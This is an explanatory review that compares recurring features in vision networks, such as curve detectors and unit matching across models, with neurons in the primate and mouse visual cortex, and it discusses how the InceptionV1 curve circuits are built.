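# Recurring Features in Vision Networks Compared with Neurons in the Visual Brain: Curves, Color Opponency and Frequency Boundaries

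## What is being compared, and why?

Convolutional neural networks are computer programs that learn to recognize what a photograph shows. Researchers have found elements inside these programs that respond to particular patterns, such as a curve at a certain angle or a border between fine texture and blur. Neuroscientists have similarly described cells in the visual brain for more than sixty years, by the patterns that make them fire. Some patterns appear in both sets of descriptions, but how closely the elements resemble the cells is an open question.

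The comparison covers three cases. Networks contain curve detectors, and area V4 of the macaque brain contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an outline. Networks contain units that one color excites and another suppresses, and primates have color-opponent cells from the retina to the cortex. Networks also contain high-low frequency detectors, which prefer fine pattern on one side and coarse pattern on the other. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described cells in the mouse brain whose receptive fields are divided in a similar way.

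Papers on artificial networks often call the networks' elements "neurons". Calling them "units" is safer because "neuron" and "cell" can then refer only to biological cells.

### How a convolutional network works

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer uses filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

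Take a gray image and a three-by-three filter whose rows each read −1, 0, 1. Over a patch with a dark left column (0) and a bright right column (1), the sum is 3. Over a uniform patch the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because each row is then uniform. This filter therefore picks out vertical edges with the bright side on the right. An edge with the bright side on the left gives −3, and here the next step comes in: rectification, which replaces every negative sum with zero. Written out in general, the response at position (x, y) is

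r(x, y) = max(0, Σ w(i, j, c) · a(x + i, y + j, c) + b)

where *a* holds the input values, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, and the sum runs over the positions (i, j) in the filter and the input channels c. In the first layer the input channels are simply red, green and blue.

Each filter produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. Because a channel applies one filter everywhere in the picture, researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single unit, such as one that responds to vertical edges wherever they occur. The filters of the next layer take these channels as input, so a unit there can combine a vertical edge in one spot with a horizontal edge in another. Between some layers, the network also applies pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood and makes the result depend less on exact position. The last layer has one output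 for each category the network can recognize.

The weights start out random. The program works through a large set of labeled photographs, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual training set is ImageNet, with over a million photographs in a thousand categories. The method became popular in 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented an eight-layer network, now known as AlexNet, that far outperformed earlier systems on ImageNet. Much of the work on individual units concerns a later network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which has around 10,000 units according to the online journal Distill.

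The labels name only objects, such as "beagle" or "teapot". The network is never explicitly trained to detect edges, curves or textures, so any detectors for them in the early layers are by-products of learning to sort objects.

### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

In primates, signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells pass through several kinds of cell in the retina and leave it along the fibers of the ganglion cells. Most of the fibers that serve conscious vision lead to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which sends signals on to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. The route that serves object recognition, called the ventral stream, continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

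*Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* summarizes evidence that neurons' preferred stimuli become more complicated from V1 to IT, starting with short oriented lines and ending with whole objects and faces. Responses also become more tolerant. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, IT neurons distinguish objects despite changes in position, size, pose and background.

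Physiologists begin describing any cell along this route with its receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence the cell's firing. A typical ganglion cell has a small, round receptive field. Light in the center excites an "on-center" cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, while an "off-center" cell does the reverse. Units in a network also have receptive fields, which grow with depth. A first-layer unit with a three-by-three filter depends on nine pixels, and a unit that applies a three-by-three filter to that layer's output depends on 25 pixels, in a five-by-five patch.

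Physiologists then vary one property of the stimulus and plot the response, which gives a tuning curve. For a cell that prefers vertical bars, the orientation tuning curve peaks at vertical and falls as the bar tilts to either side.

### Simple and complex cells

This way of describing a cell type follows David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cats. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they recorded from one cell at a time in forty anesthetized cats while projecting patterns of light on a screen. They sorted 303 cortical cells into 233 with "simple" receptive fields and 70 with "complex" ones.

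A simple cell has side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory regions separated by straight boundaries. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus is a slit of light that just fills the excitatory strip, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees greatly reduces or abolishes the response. Diffuse light has little effect because the regions cancel, much as the weights of the small filter above cancel over a uniform patch. A cell is simple if a map of its regions, made with small spots of light, lets the experimenter predict roughly how it will respond to other shapes.

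No such map works for complex cells. They are as selective for orientation as simple cells, but they tolerate shifts in position. One cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within about 16 degrees of the visual field (a thumb at arm's length covers about two), provided the bright side stayed on the left. The division between simple and complex cells was less clear than the counts suggest. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, were less certain about their regions, and acknowledged that some might have proved complex on closer study.

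Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the cortex might build these fields. If several on-center geniculate cells with their centers in a row all excite one cortical cell, that cell will prefer a bar along the row. If several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but staggered positions excite another cell, that cell will respond to a bar of that orientation anywhere across those positions. They called these schemes "obviously tentative".

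Lindsay (2020) recounts in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that Kunihiko Fukushima turned this tentative scheme into a working computer model, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Its "S-cells" applied the same grid of weights at every image position, and its "C-cells" combined S-cells with the same preference at neighboring positions. Filtering and pooling in today's networks descend from these two steps. Because engineers built this layout into the networks, its resemblance to the visual system counts for little as evidence. Lindsay concludes that a network has to match the visual system in ways nobody designed into it.

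The best-established match of that sort is in the first layer. After training on photographs, many first-layer filters turn into small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade toward the edges. This shape is called a Gabor function, a sine wave multiplied by a bell curve. The same functions describe the receptive fields of orientation-tuned simple cells well, as *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* notes, though V1 also contains cells with no orientation preference. Researchers agree that oriented filters occur in both systems but disagree about what happens in deeper layers.

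### Finding the preferred image

Beyond the first layer, trial and error with bars and spots becomes unreliable. Hubel and Wiesel had already noticed this problem with complex cells, where an experimenter who tries one shape after another may over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus is.

In a network, every step from pixels to response is a known calculation. A technique called feature visualization uses this to find images that activate a chosen unit. A program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to make the unit respond more strongly, and repeats. For a curve detector, the result is an image full of curves. A single image can be misleading. In an example from *Feature Visualization* (2017), the computed image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several different images, some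 had no eyes, but all had fur. A photograph of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur also activated the unit.

The same calculation is impossible on a living neuron because nobody can read its full wiring. Neuroscientists instead record a neuron's responses to thousands of photographs, train a network to predict those responses, and run the optimization on this network, called a "digital twin". The resulting image is the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI. They then show the image to the animal to check that the real neuron responds as predicted. Ding and colleagues trained their twins on mouse responses to about 5,000 photographs. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new images, corrected for noise in the recordings, was 0.71. They also tested the method on simulated simple cells, whose MEIs are known in advance, and it produced the expected striped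 patches.

### Why a biological match matters for networks

Interest in the comparison grew among neural network researchers with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group at OpenAI that made three claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of meaningful features that people can study and understand. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, and is often just one unit. The second is that the weights between features form small, readable algorithms, called circuits. The third, called universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

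The group called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839, two of which survive in some form while the third was badly wrong. They rated their evidence for universality as anecdotal because it consisted of a couple of low-level features that recurred in several networks. The question still matters because, if universality holds, researchers could hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across networks. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important models one by one.

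Two networks trained on the same photographs by the same method may resemble each other only because of that shared training. An animal's visual system has a different physical makeup and history, and it never trained on a thousand labeled categories. A feature found in both networks and animals would more plausibly come from the structure of visual scenes or the demands of interpreting them. The argument would be stronger if network design owed nothing to the brain, but Fukushima's network drew on Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex.

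Olah and colleagues gave special weight to the order of discovery. Neuroscientists had described curvature-tuned neurons long before anyone looked for curve detectors in networks, so researchers could be finding what they had learned to expect. A feature found first in networks and only later in animals would avoid this problem, and the group wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors, which had at first puzzled the group, as a candidate.

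### What counts as a match

Whether such evidence exists depends on what counts as the same feature. The weakest standard is the *same preferred stimulus*, meaning that the image that best drives the unit looks like the image that best drives the neuron. Two elements can meet this standard and still behave quite differently. For example, a simple cell and a complex cell may respond most strongly to the same striped patch, yet sliding the stripes sideways silences the simple cell while the complex cell keeps firing.

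A stricter standard is that a network unit and a neuron have the *same tuning and invariances*. Ding and colleagues separate selectivity, the features that evoke the strongest response, from invariance, the changes to the image that leave the response high. To map invariance, they computed twenty images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but all drove it strongly in the model. The images were nearly identical for simulated simple cells, while for simulated complex cells they kept the same orientation but the stripes shifted. A unit and a neuron can share a preferred stimulus without meeting this standard, even for orientation. Lindsay, for example, cites work that found network units and neurons alike in how they respond to stimulus size but different in their orientation tuning.

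The most demanding standard is the *same construction*, meaning that both systems build the feature from similar earlier features, combined in a similar way. Two systems could have the same tuning curve but different wiring. This standard is laborious but possible to test between two networks. Olah and colleagues would want to find matching features in several successive layers of each network, then show that the weights between them have the same structure. In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel thought the ideal would be to examine every cell that feeds into a given neuron, but judged the techniques of 1962 "hopelessly inadequate" for it. Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset, which combines neurons' responses with a map of their connections in mouse visual cortex. They found that neurons in the upper layers of V1 tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them input, as expected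 from Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells.

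## Do different vision networks learn the same features?

A feature that forms in only one network could be an accident of that network. Comparing curve detectors with V4 neurons makes more sense if separately trained networks form curve detectors. The evidence that they do ranges from one group's inspection of a handful of networks to measurements across 162 networks.

### A catalog of one network

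In 2020 the OpenAI group that proposed universality sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, which are sets of units that detect variations of one pattern, such as a dozen units that prefer the same shape at different angles. For each unit, the group examined an image computed to activate it as strongly as possible, the photographs that activate it most, and its strongest connections to neighboring layers.

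The families change with depth. Gabor filters and color-contrast detectors make up most of the first layer. Some second-layer units respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark, much as complex cells tolerate shifts in position. About a quarter of the third layer's units detect lines, and a few respond to tiny curves or corners. Larger curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in the fourth layer, and the fifth adds detectors for object boundaries, spirals, fur and small heads.

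The group suspected that some of these families were "real" but called many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them. They had studied a few families at length and many units for only a few minutes. They thought the family that detects parting fur was probably a product of training on ImageNet, where about a hundred of the thousand categories are kinds of dog. The same families seemed to recur in other networks, but a catalog of one network cannot establish that.

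The group planned a separate article to test recurrence. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) begins with the claim that "every vision model we've explored in detail contains neurons which detect curves". Its notes describe a plan for three articles, on the behavior of curve detectors, their wiring, and a comparison between models. The second, *Curve Circuits*, came out in January 2021. The third seems never to have appeared, and it is not among the nine articles in Distill's index for the series. The journal went on hiatus in July 2021 but still allowed existing series to add articles (Distill, 2021).

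The claim about "every vision model" is therefore based on the group's inspection of a small number of networks. Olah and colleagues published pictures of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also mentioned InceptionV3, plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, but gave no counts. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides about the project, Olah described the work as "mostly focused on one model" and listed recurrence across models as an open question.

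Cammarata and colleagues noted that curve detectors in many networks, including some trained on Places365, also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve. This shared quirk is better evidence that networks learn the same features than a shared preference for curves, because nobody would have included it in the definition of a curve detector. Still, we cannot tell from pictures what fraction of one network's units have a counterpart in another, or how close the counterparts are.

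### Matching units one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already studied this question quantitatively in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random starting weights. Researchers call this a difference in "random seed", the number from which a program generates its random values. All four copies chose the right category for between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the test photographs.

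The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. The researchers had to identify counterparts by their responses. They ran the same photographs through two copies and calculated a correlation for every pair of units in the same layer:

c(i, j) = mean[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* is the response of unit *i* in the first copy and *yⱼ* is the response of unit *j* in the second, at the same position in the same photograph. Each unit's mean response is μ and its standard deviation is σ. If unit *i* gives 0, 1, 0 and 3 at four positions and unit *j* gives 0, 10, 0 and 30, their correlation is 1, because correlation depends on the pattern of responses, not their overall strength. The first layer has 96 units, so comparing every pair gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations.

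Li and colleagues then paired the units in two ways. The looser method pairs each unit with its most highly correlated partner, even if another unit has the same partner. One-to-one matching searches for the set of pairs that uses every unit exactly once and has the highest total correlation.

With the looser method, correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1, for units with almost perfect counterparts in the other copy, to about 0.3, for units with none. The same spread appeared in all five convolutional layers. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth, so networks can agree on edge filters and still differ on the more complicated features in later layers.

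One-to-one matching gave some units much worse partners. Li and colleagues suggested that the copies may have different numbers of units for the same job. If one copy has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth is left with an almost unrelated partner. Further analysis supported a related idea, that small groups of units in the two copies cover the same set of features but divide it up differently, as two maps can cover one city with differently rotated grids. Searching for one unit that behaves like one neuron could miss a feature that the network spreads over such a group.

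These results are the clearest evidence against a strong form of universality. The networks had the same design and training photographs, so chance in the starting weights was enough to decide whether a network formed a dedicated unit for some features. If a study finds no match for a neuron in one network, a second copy trained from different starting weights might have one. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiment cannot settle how much the starting weights matter in larger ones.

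A high correlation also does not prove that two units detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a unit that detects fur texture and a unit that detects a dog's body, which would respond together on most photographs of dogs. Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same. That check guards against a poor choice of formula, but it does not answer the objection about fur and dogs, because both measures depend on which photographs the researchers use.

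### From copies to different designs

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended matching by correlation to eight networks with different designs and training methods. Some were trained to classify labeled photographs, others were trained on unlabeled images or images with captions, and three generated new pictures. The set included vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and let every patch draw information from every other patch in each layer. A convolutional filter, by contrast, combines only neighboring positions.

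The method starts with 1,600 images from one of the picture-generating networks. A program feeds these images to the other networks and correlates the units' responses. It keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five most correlated partners. A unit in the generating network counts as shared if it has such a partner in every network compared, and the program then groups shared units that behave alike. This typically produced about 50 shared concepts, including object parts such as a person's head or hand, as well as contours, shading and the color red.

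Fifty is a small number compared with the thousands of units in each network. Requiring a partner in every network is strict, so the count probably misses features that only some of the networks share. But the procedure sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be paired as each other's best match without being very similar.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, followed up by asking what happens to shared units as networks grow. For vision, they paired transformers that analyze images with transformers that generate them, at sizes from about 80 million to 5 billion adjustable weights. They used a stricter rule, under which two units match only if each is the other's single best partner. The number of shared units *R* rose with the total number of units *N* according to a power law:

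R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

An exponent below 1 means that the number of shared units grows more slowly than the total number of units. If α is 0.6, for example, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared proportion is about 40 percent as large. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no trend with size, which suggests that the pattern comes from learning rather than the matching rule.

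Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent by treating units as a scarce resource. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A network with more features to represent than units can reserve nearly pure units for the most useful features and mix the others together. Two networks will then have matching pure units but mix the remaining features differently.

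Suppose the usefulness of the *r*-th most useful feature falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Suppose also that a network has a total amount of "purity" proportional to *N* to divide among its features, and that each further bit of purity on the same feature helps less. The best division gives feature *r* a purity of (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to some cutoff rank r₀, and none after that. The total purity then grows in proportion to r₀^β. Since that total is also proportional to *N*, r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features pure enough to match. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

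The model predicts that shared units should become purer in larger networks while the others become more mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 pictures that most excited each of several hundred units and asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can analyze images, whether each unit's pictures had a single visual feature in common. As network size increased, the proportion of units that passed rose among shared units and fell among the others. An AI judge is imprecise, and the researchers treat the result as a comparison between groups of units, not an assessment of any single unit.

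### Features that no single unit carries

If networks mix features across units, matching units one by one will miss much of what the networks share. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many rarely active features. It calculates strengths for more candidate features than the layer has units, based on the layer's activity at one image position, and keeps only the strongest few. It is trained to rebuild the original activity from those few with as little error as possible. Each resulting feature corresponds to a combination of units.

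*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this method to every layer of three transformers: ViT, trained on labeled photographs; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and CLIP, trained on images with captions. In a blind test of randomly chosen features and raw units, both the researchers and 16 outside participants rated the features easier to interpret in every layer. The researchers then labeled about 6,600 features by hand. In all three transformers, colors and lines dominated the early layers and objects the later ones, roughly the same progression as in convolutional networks.

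They also looked for curve detectors. They drew artificial images whose patches contained curves of various angles and curvatures, and plotted each feature's strongest response at each angle. Several features in the ViT's second layer each responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the range of angles. InceptionV1's curve detectors show the same arrangement when plotted this way. These results extend the evidence for curve detectors to a network without convolutional layers, using controlled stimuli as well as photographs.

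The two sets of detectors differ in scale. The ViT's patches are 16 pixels wide, and each test curve fit inside one patch. InceptionV1's best-known curve detectors prefer curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, which would look almost straight within a 16-pixel patch. The ViT's early features also depend on the patch grid, which convolutional filters don't have. One feature responds to an L-shaped corner that lines up with a patch but not to the same corner split between patches.

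Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each network leaves the researcher to decide which features correspond. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this step by training one set of features for three transformers at once: DINOv2, a ViT trained on labels, and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions. At each training step, the program picks one of the three at random and converts its final-layer activity into a short list of active features, *Z*. It then tries to rebuild the activity *A* of all three networks from that one list, using a separate set of weights *D* for each:

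error = ‖A₁ − Z·D₁‖ + ‖A₂ − Z·D₂‖ + ‖A₃ − Z·D₃‖

Features present in all three networks reduce this error the most. The shared features included colors, curves, animals' haunches and the faces of crowds. For some of them, the researchers computed a separate preferred image for each network, and the images for the curve feature showed curves.

The procedure favors shared features, so finding some is not surprising. Two other results are more informative. Features shared by more of the networks tended to matter more for rebuilding the networks' activity, and DINOv2 had some features that the other two lacked. Joint training also found shared features that separately trained autoencoders had not. It is hard to tell whether separate training misses real features or joint training encourages the program to merge features that are only similar.

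### Scoring 162 networks

In the largest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 networks. For each network, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the second-to-last layer. These similarities do not depend on how a network divides features among its units, so the comparison does not require matching units and avoids the problem of rotated grids.

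The researchers then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 "dimensions", each a list of weights, one per photograph. A dimension might have high weights for all the animals or all the red things. To score a dimension, they used one-to-one matching to find its counterpart in each of the other 161 networks, measured the overlap between the two lists of weights, averaged the results, and corrected for chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that every network has the same dimension.

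The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network had a median agreement of only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64 percent of what was realistically possible. Untrained networks scored near the bottom. Mahner and colleagues concluded that convergence is "far from complete". Dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to its table of similarities as widely shared ones did.

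Participants recruited online then looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions and 4 percent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 percent grouped photographs at least partly by kind of object. Dimensions based only on color, texture or other visual properties were no more common among the shared dimensions than among the rest.

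That finding comes from the second-to-last layer, where a network has nearly finished sorting objects, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the recurrence of edge and curve detectors. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the shared dimensions were again easier to interpret, and they had less to do with kinds of object. The study is therefore more relevant to the general claim of universality than to curve detectors.

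### Why the networks are not independent samples

The networks in these studies have too much in common to have developed curve detectors independently, so finding the detectors in ten networks would not amount to ten separate pieces of evidence.

| Study | Networks compared | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Everything except the random seed |
| Olah and colleagues | 4 pictured | Convolution, ImageNet |
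| *Rosetta Neurons* | 8 | ImageNet, for six of them |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 3 | Transformer design |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | 3 | Transformer design |
| Mahner and colleagues | 162 | Convolution for 99, ImageNet for at least 74 |

If fur detectors form because ImageNet contains so many dogs, they will recur across networks trained on ImageNet, and their recurrence will be evidence only of what ImageNet contains. Convolution can also make networks learn similar features, because its small filters favor local features such as edges and curves even before training.

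Li and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues, and Thasarathan and colleagues all tested for matches using ImageNet photographs or images generated from ImageNet's categories. Two units that respond alike on those images might respond differently on others.

Mahner and colleagues tried to separate these influences by comparing networks that differ in one respect. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, design had no statistically significant effect on the scores. This is limited evidence that design doesn't matter, because only six of the 64 networks had one type of design and three had another, and the estimate is compatible with design explaining anywhere from 0 to 29 percent of the variation. Another limitation is that the score measures agreement with a collection of mostly convolutional networks.

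The task and the training images had clearer effects. Among 25 networks that had the same design and training images but were each trained on a different task, average scores by type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. The median for all 162 networks was 0.22. Of the 25, networks trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest, and the one trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. In a separate set of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on the most varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

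Training on a different large collection of web images made little difference. Seven networks of one design, each trained on a different collection, had more similar scores than seven networks picked at random, so the shared dimensions probably do not depend on the peculiarities of a single collection. But all seven collections consist of pictures that people chose to put online, usually with a recognizable subject, and the networks could agree partly because people tend to photograph the same kinds of things.

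## What do curve detectors in networks respond to, and how are they built?

Many networks form units that researchers call curve detectors, but a unit does not necessarily detect curves just because the image computed to activate it is full of arcs. The most thorough tests concern ten units in mixed3b (or 3b), the fifth layer of InceptionV1. The OpenAI group chose curves partly because a computer can draw them easily. Only a few layers separate these units from the pixels, so researchers can also trace their wiring back to the image.

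Many of the detailed tests used unit 3b:379. The group wanted to show that curves themselves make the unit fire, that it responds to curves of many sizes and appearances, and that it has no unrelated second function. The group also argued that the ten units together cover every orientation. Later work has changed this claim more than the others.

### Responses to photographs

Every image that the group computed to excite 3b:379 contained curves, even when it rewarded the program for making the images differ. This test can reveal that a unit responds to several different things, as it did for a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

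Computed images show only what excites a unit most. To study weaker responses, the group ran ImageNet photographs through the network. The sum for 3b:379 before rectification averages about −200, and the unit fires only when the sum is above zero, which happens in about 11 percent of cases. Strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

The strongest responses come from clear curves like those in the computed images. Weaker responses come from curves that are too flat, slightly tilted or otherwise flawed. Sums near zero mostly come from straight lines, pictures without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative sums come from curves turned further than that.

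Many of the photographs that excite the unit most show clocks, so the group tested whether it was a clock detector by working out which patterns in a photograph caused the response. They multiplied each activity in the preceding layer by its weight to get that activity's contribution to the unit's sum. They then used a program to compute images of the patterns behind the largest contributions, and these images showed curves.

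One member of the group also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit, into those with a curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The labels matched the strength of the response well. But the labeler could see no curve in some photographs that excited the unit, and the contribution images revealed faint ones. The group suggested that the unit might be better at detecting curves than the labeler, who had begun to see afterimages after hundreds of pictures. That argument is partly circular, because the contribution images are built from units in the preceding layer, some of which are curve detectors themselves, so they might show a curve even if the photograph contained none.

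Weak responses vastly outnumber strong ones, so a simple count of the cases in which the unit fires would make it look unselective. The group instead weighted each response strength *a* by its probability *p(a)*:

contribution of strength a = a · p(a)

The unit's average response is the sum of each response size multiplied by how often it occurs. A response of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 cases contributes as much as a response of 100 that occurs once in 100. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the average. The researchers thought the rest could come from labeling errors and from noisy images that make the unit misfire.

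The test is much less informative about how many curves the unit misses. The group estimated that most of the photographs labeled as curves produced little or no response. However, there are so many photographs with little or no response that even a small rate of labeling errors among them would produce this result, and the group declined to calculate what share of all curves the unit detects.

### Responses to drawn curves

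Photographs do not come with measurements of the curves in them, so the group used stimuli it could control. A curve's orientation spans a full 360 degrees, because a curve looks different upside down, while a line does not. The group rotated photographs that excited one unit. That unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as the response faded, the unit with the next orientation began to fire.

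The group then drew artificial curves, varying orientation and radius independently, and plotted the response to every combination. The best drawings excited 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to ImageNet, and had about the same orientation and curvature as the curves in its computed images. Filling in the shape or changing its brightness made little difference. The units respond more when the two sides of the curve differ in color, but the particular colors matter little.

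Curve detectors are narrowly tuned to orientation, with the response mostly gone about 45 degrees from the peak. They are broadly tuned to radius and respond to a wide range on either side of their usual 60 pixels or so. They also respond weakly to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. The range of orientations they respond to widens as curves get tighter, because a tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one of the same length.

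Curve detectors respond weakly to edges, so they might detect anything with the right tilt. The group tested this with angles. An angle excited a unit when either of its lines matched the slope of the preferred curve, and excited it most when both lines roughly followed the curve. The group then rounded off the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the strongest response increased with every step. The units therefore respond to angles to the extent that they resemble a curve.

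The plots also showed thin streaks in the region of strong response, where barely visible changes in orientation or curvature shifted the response by several standard deviations. This fragility appears as early as the network's second layer. A smooth tuning curve can hide it, so two elements with the same average tuning might react very differently to a slightly altered image.

### Small perpendicular lines

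The images computed for curve detectors also show the short perpendicular lines that recur across networks. They stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, and the group called the detectors' weak preference for them "combing". An image computed for one V4 neuron in a macaque had similar lines.

The group offered several explanations without choosing one. Many curved objects have lines perpendicular to the curve, including spoked wheels and clock faces with marks around the rim. Combing might help the network use curve detectors to recognize fur, or perpendicular lines might increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. Combing could also be a side effect of the wiring that lets line detectors distinguish a single line from a repeating texture. Line detectors show combing too, which makes explanations based on round objects less convincing.

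### How the network builds a curve detector

The ten curve detectors are built up over five layers. Most of the first layer's Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite weights. Some second-layer units add the two filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The third layer combines these units into detectors for lines and tiny curves, and the fourth has better line detectors and early curve detectors. The final curve detectors, in layer 3b, combine the fourth layer's line and early curve detectors.

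*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces connections from color-contrast units to line detectors. A change of color across the line excites the line detector, whatever the colors are, and a change of color along the line inhibits it. This probably helps explain why curve detectors respond more strongly to a color difference, regardless of the particular colors.

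The clearest part of the wiring is the step from early curve detectors to the ten 3b units. Each 3b unit applies a five-by-five filter to the previous layer, so 25 weights connect it to each early curve detector. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer similar orientations, the strong positive weights are arranged in a curve. The 3b unit fires when the early detector detects small pieces of curve all along the path of the larger curve. When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along that path are negative.

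The negative weights matter because an arch and an upside-down arch both have a horizontal stretch in the middle, so a line detector responds to both. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers still respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the 3b units do not, probably because of these negative weights.

In four 3b units spaced 90 degrees apart, the researchers found that the curve of weights rotates with the unit's preferred orientation. Each unit is excited by the early detector of its own orientation and inhibited by the opposite one. They chose these four because their weights were unusually clean. The network makes the connection in two stages with rectification in between, but the researchers simplified the calculation by multiplying the two sets of weights together and ignoring the rectification. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

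*Curve Circuits* tested the explanation by rebuilding the detectors without training. According to Olah, the replica had hundreds of units over five layers, and a small program filled in its weights. One member of the group chose the roughly 50,000 values without consulting the original network's weights. The symmetry made this manageable, because the wiring of one detector also gives the wiring of its rotated copies. The replica and the original detectors responded similarly to the same drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

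The replica is good evidence that lines and small curves, combined as the researchers describe, are enough to produce the tuning. It is weaker evidence that the original units work only this way. The replica was less robust than the original to changes in color and texture, so part of what makes the original units useful on photographs must come from connections that the simplified account leaves out.

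### Orientations that no unit covers

The ten units do not cover the circle evenly. A plot of their responses around a full turn showed two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. "Double curve" detectors, units in the same layer that respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly explain this because they fill some of the gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations in combinations of units. From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the curve detectors are concentrated in 3b's five-by-five branch. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on about 5 billion samples of that branch's activity on ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as the branch has units. Training favored positions with strong activity,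 since most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce very little.

Gorton then tested the resulting features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations that no single unit responded to. The layer's activity therefore carries information about those curves, but spread over units that also respond to other things.

The autoencoder also divided some of the mixed units into separate features. One double curve detector, 3b:359, contributed mainly to three features, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features, which pushes them to use fewer features at a time. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This supports the idea that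 the unit combines two separate features, although the penalty could also have split what is really one feature.

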